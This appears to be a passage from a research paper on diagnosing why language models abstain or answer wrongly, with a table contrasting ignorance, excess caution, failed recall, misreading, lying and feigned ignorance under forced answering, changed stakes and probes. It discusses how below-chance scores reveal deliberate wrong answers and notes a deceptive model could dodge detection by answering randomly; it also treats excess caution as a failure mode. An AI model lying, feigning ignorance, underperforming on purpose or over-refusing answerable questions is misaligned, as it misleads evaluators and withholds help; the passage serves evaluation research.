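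| Explanation | Free to abstain | Forced to answer | Changed stakes | Neutral questioning | Probe comparing candidate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignorance** | abstains or guesses | right no more often than chance | may guess more or less, without knowing more | "I don't know" or unstable answers | can't pick out the right answer |
| **Excess caution** | abstains | often right | should answer more when errors cost less | often right, with modest confidence | ranks the right answer high |
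| **Failed recall** | abstains or gives a wrong answer | usually wrong | little change | still fails, but may succeed with a cue or more reasoning | may rank the right answer high |
| **Misread internal information** | often gives the same wrong answer, or always YES | at or below chance on two-option questions | no consistent improvement | same errors, but new wording or examples may correct them | separates right from wrong, as the logit margin may also do |
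| **Lying** | gives a false answer when it has a reason to | false while the reason remains | becomes truthful when the reason disappears | right, unless it lies there too | may rank the right answer high even while the model lies |
| **Feigned ignorance** | abstains when it has a reason to | right if it drops the pretence, otherwise deliberately wrong | depends on what a right answer would lead to | right, or "I don't know" if it keeps up the pretence | may rank the right answer high |

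The stakes column is the least reliable for detecting caution. Many models barely respond to stated penalties, so a model that does not respond to them may still be too cautious.

An overly cautious model and one that feigns ignorance but drops the pretence when forced to answer will both decline questions they can answer correctly under forcing. Comparing free and forced answers therefore can't tell them apart. An evaluator can do so only by changing the consequences of a right answer, and only if the evaluator happens to choose a consequence that affects the model's behaviour.

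When a model gives the same false answer under neutral questioning, it is hard to tell whether it is lying or misreading information. A probe may find the right answer in both cases. If worked examples fix the problem, that suggests misreading, since Villuri and colleagues' smallest model improved this way, but a lying model might also respond to examples of truthful answers. A sincere false belief produces the same false answers, though a probe would then tend to favour the falsehood.

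A model that deliberately gives too many wrong answers can reveal that it knows the right ones. A model that guesses on 100 true/false questions will get 40 or fewer right less than 3% of the time, so a much lower score means that it has information about the answers. A low score doesn't prove deceit, because it can also result from common misconceptions or from misreading, as with the models that ranked right and wrong answers in reverse. A deceptive model could avoid detection by choosing answers at random.

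If a model withholds answers it knows and also claims ignorance under neutral questioning, its answers can't show whether the ignorance is real or feigned. A probe that ranks the right answers first would be evidence against ignorance, but a probe that fails to do so wouldn't prove ignorance. Outside testers usually can't run a probe.

Even if a probe finds the information, the model could be either feigning ignorance or failing to recall it, since in both cases it has the information but doesn't produce it when forced to answer. If the model can complete "Oasis" from its first letters, failed recall is more likely, but a model that was pretending to be ignorant might also stop pretending once the cue had revealed most of the answer.
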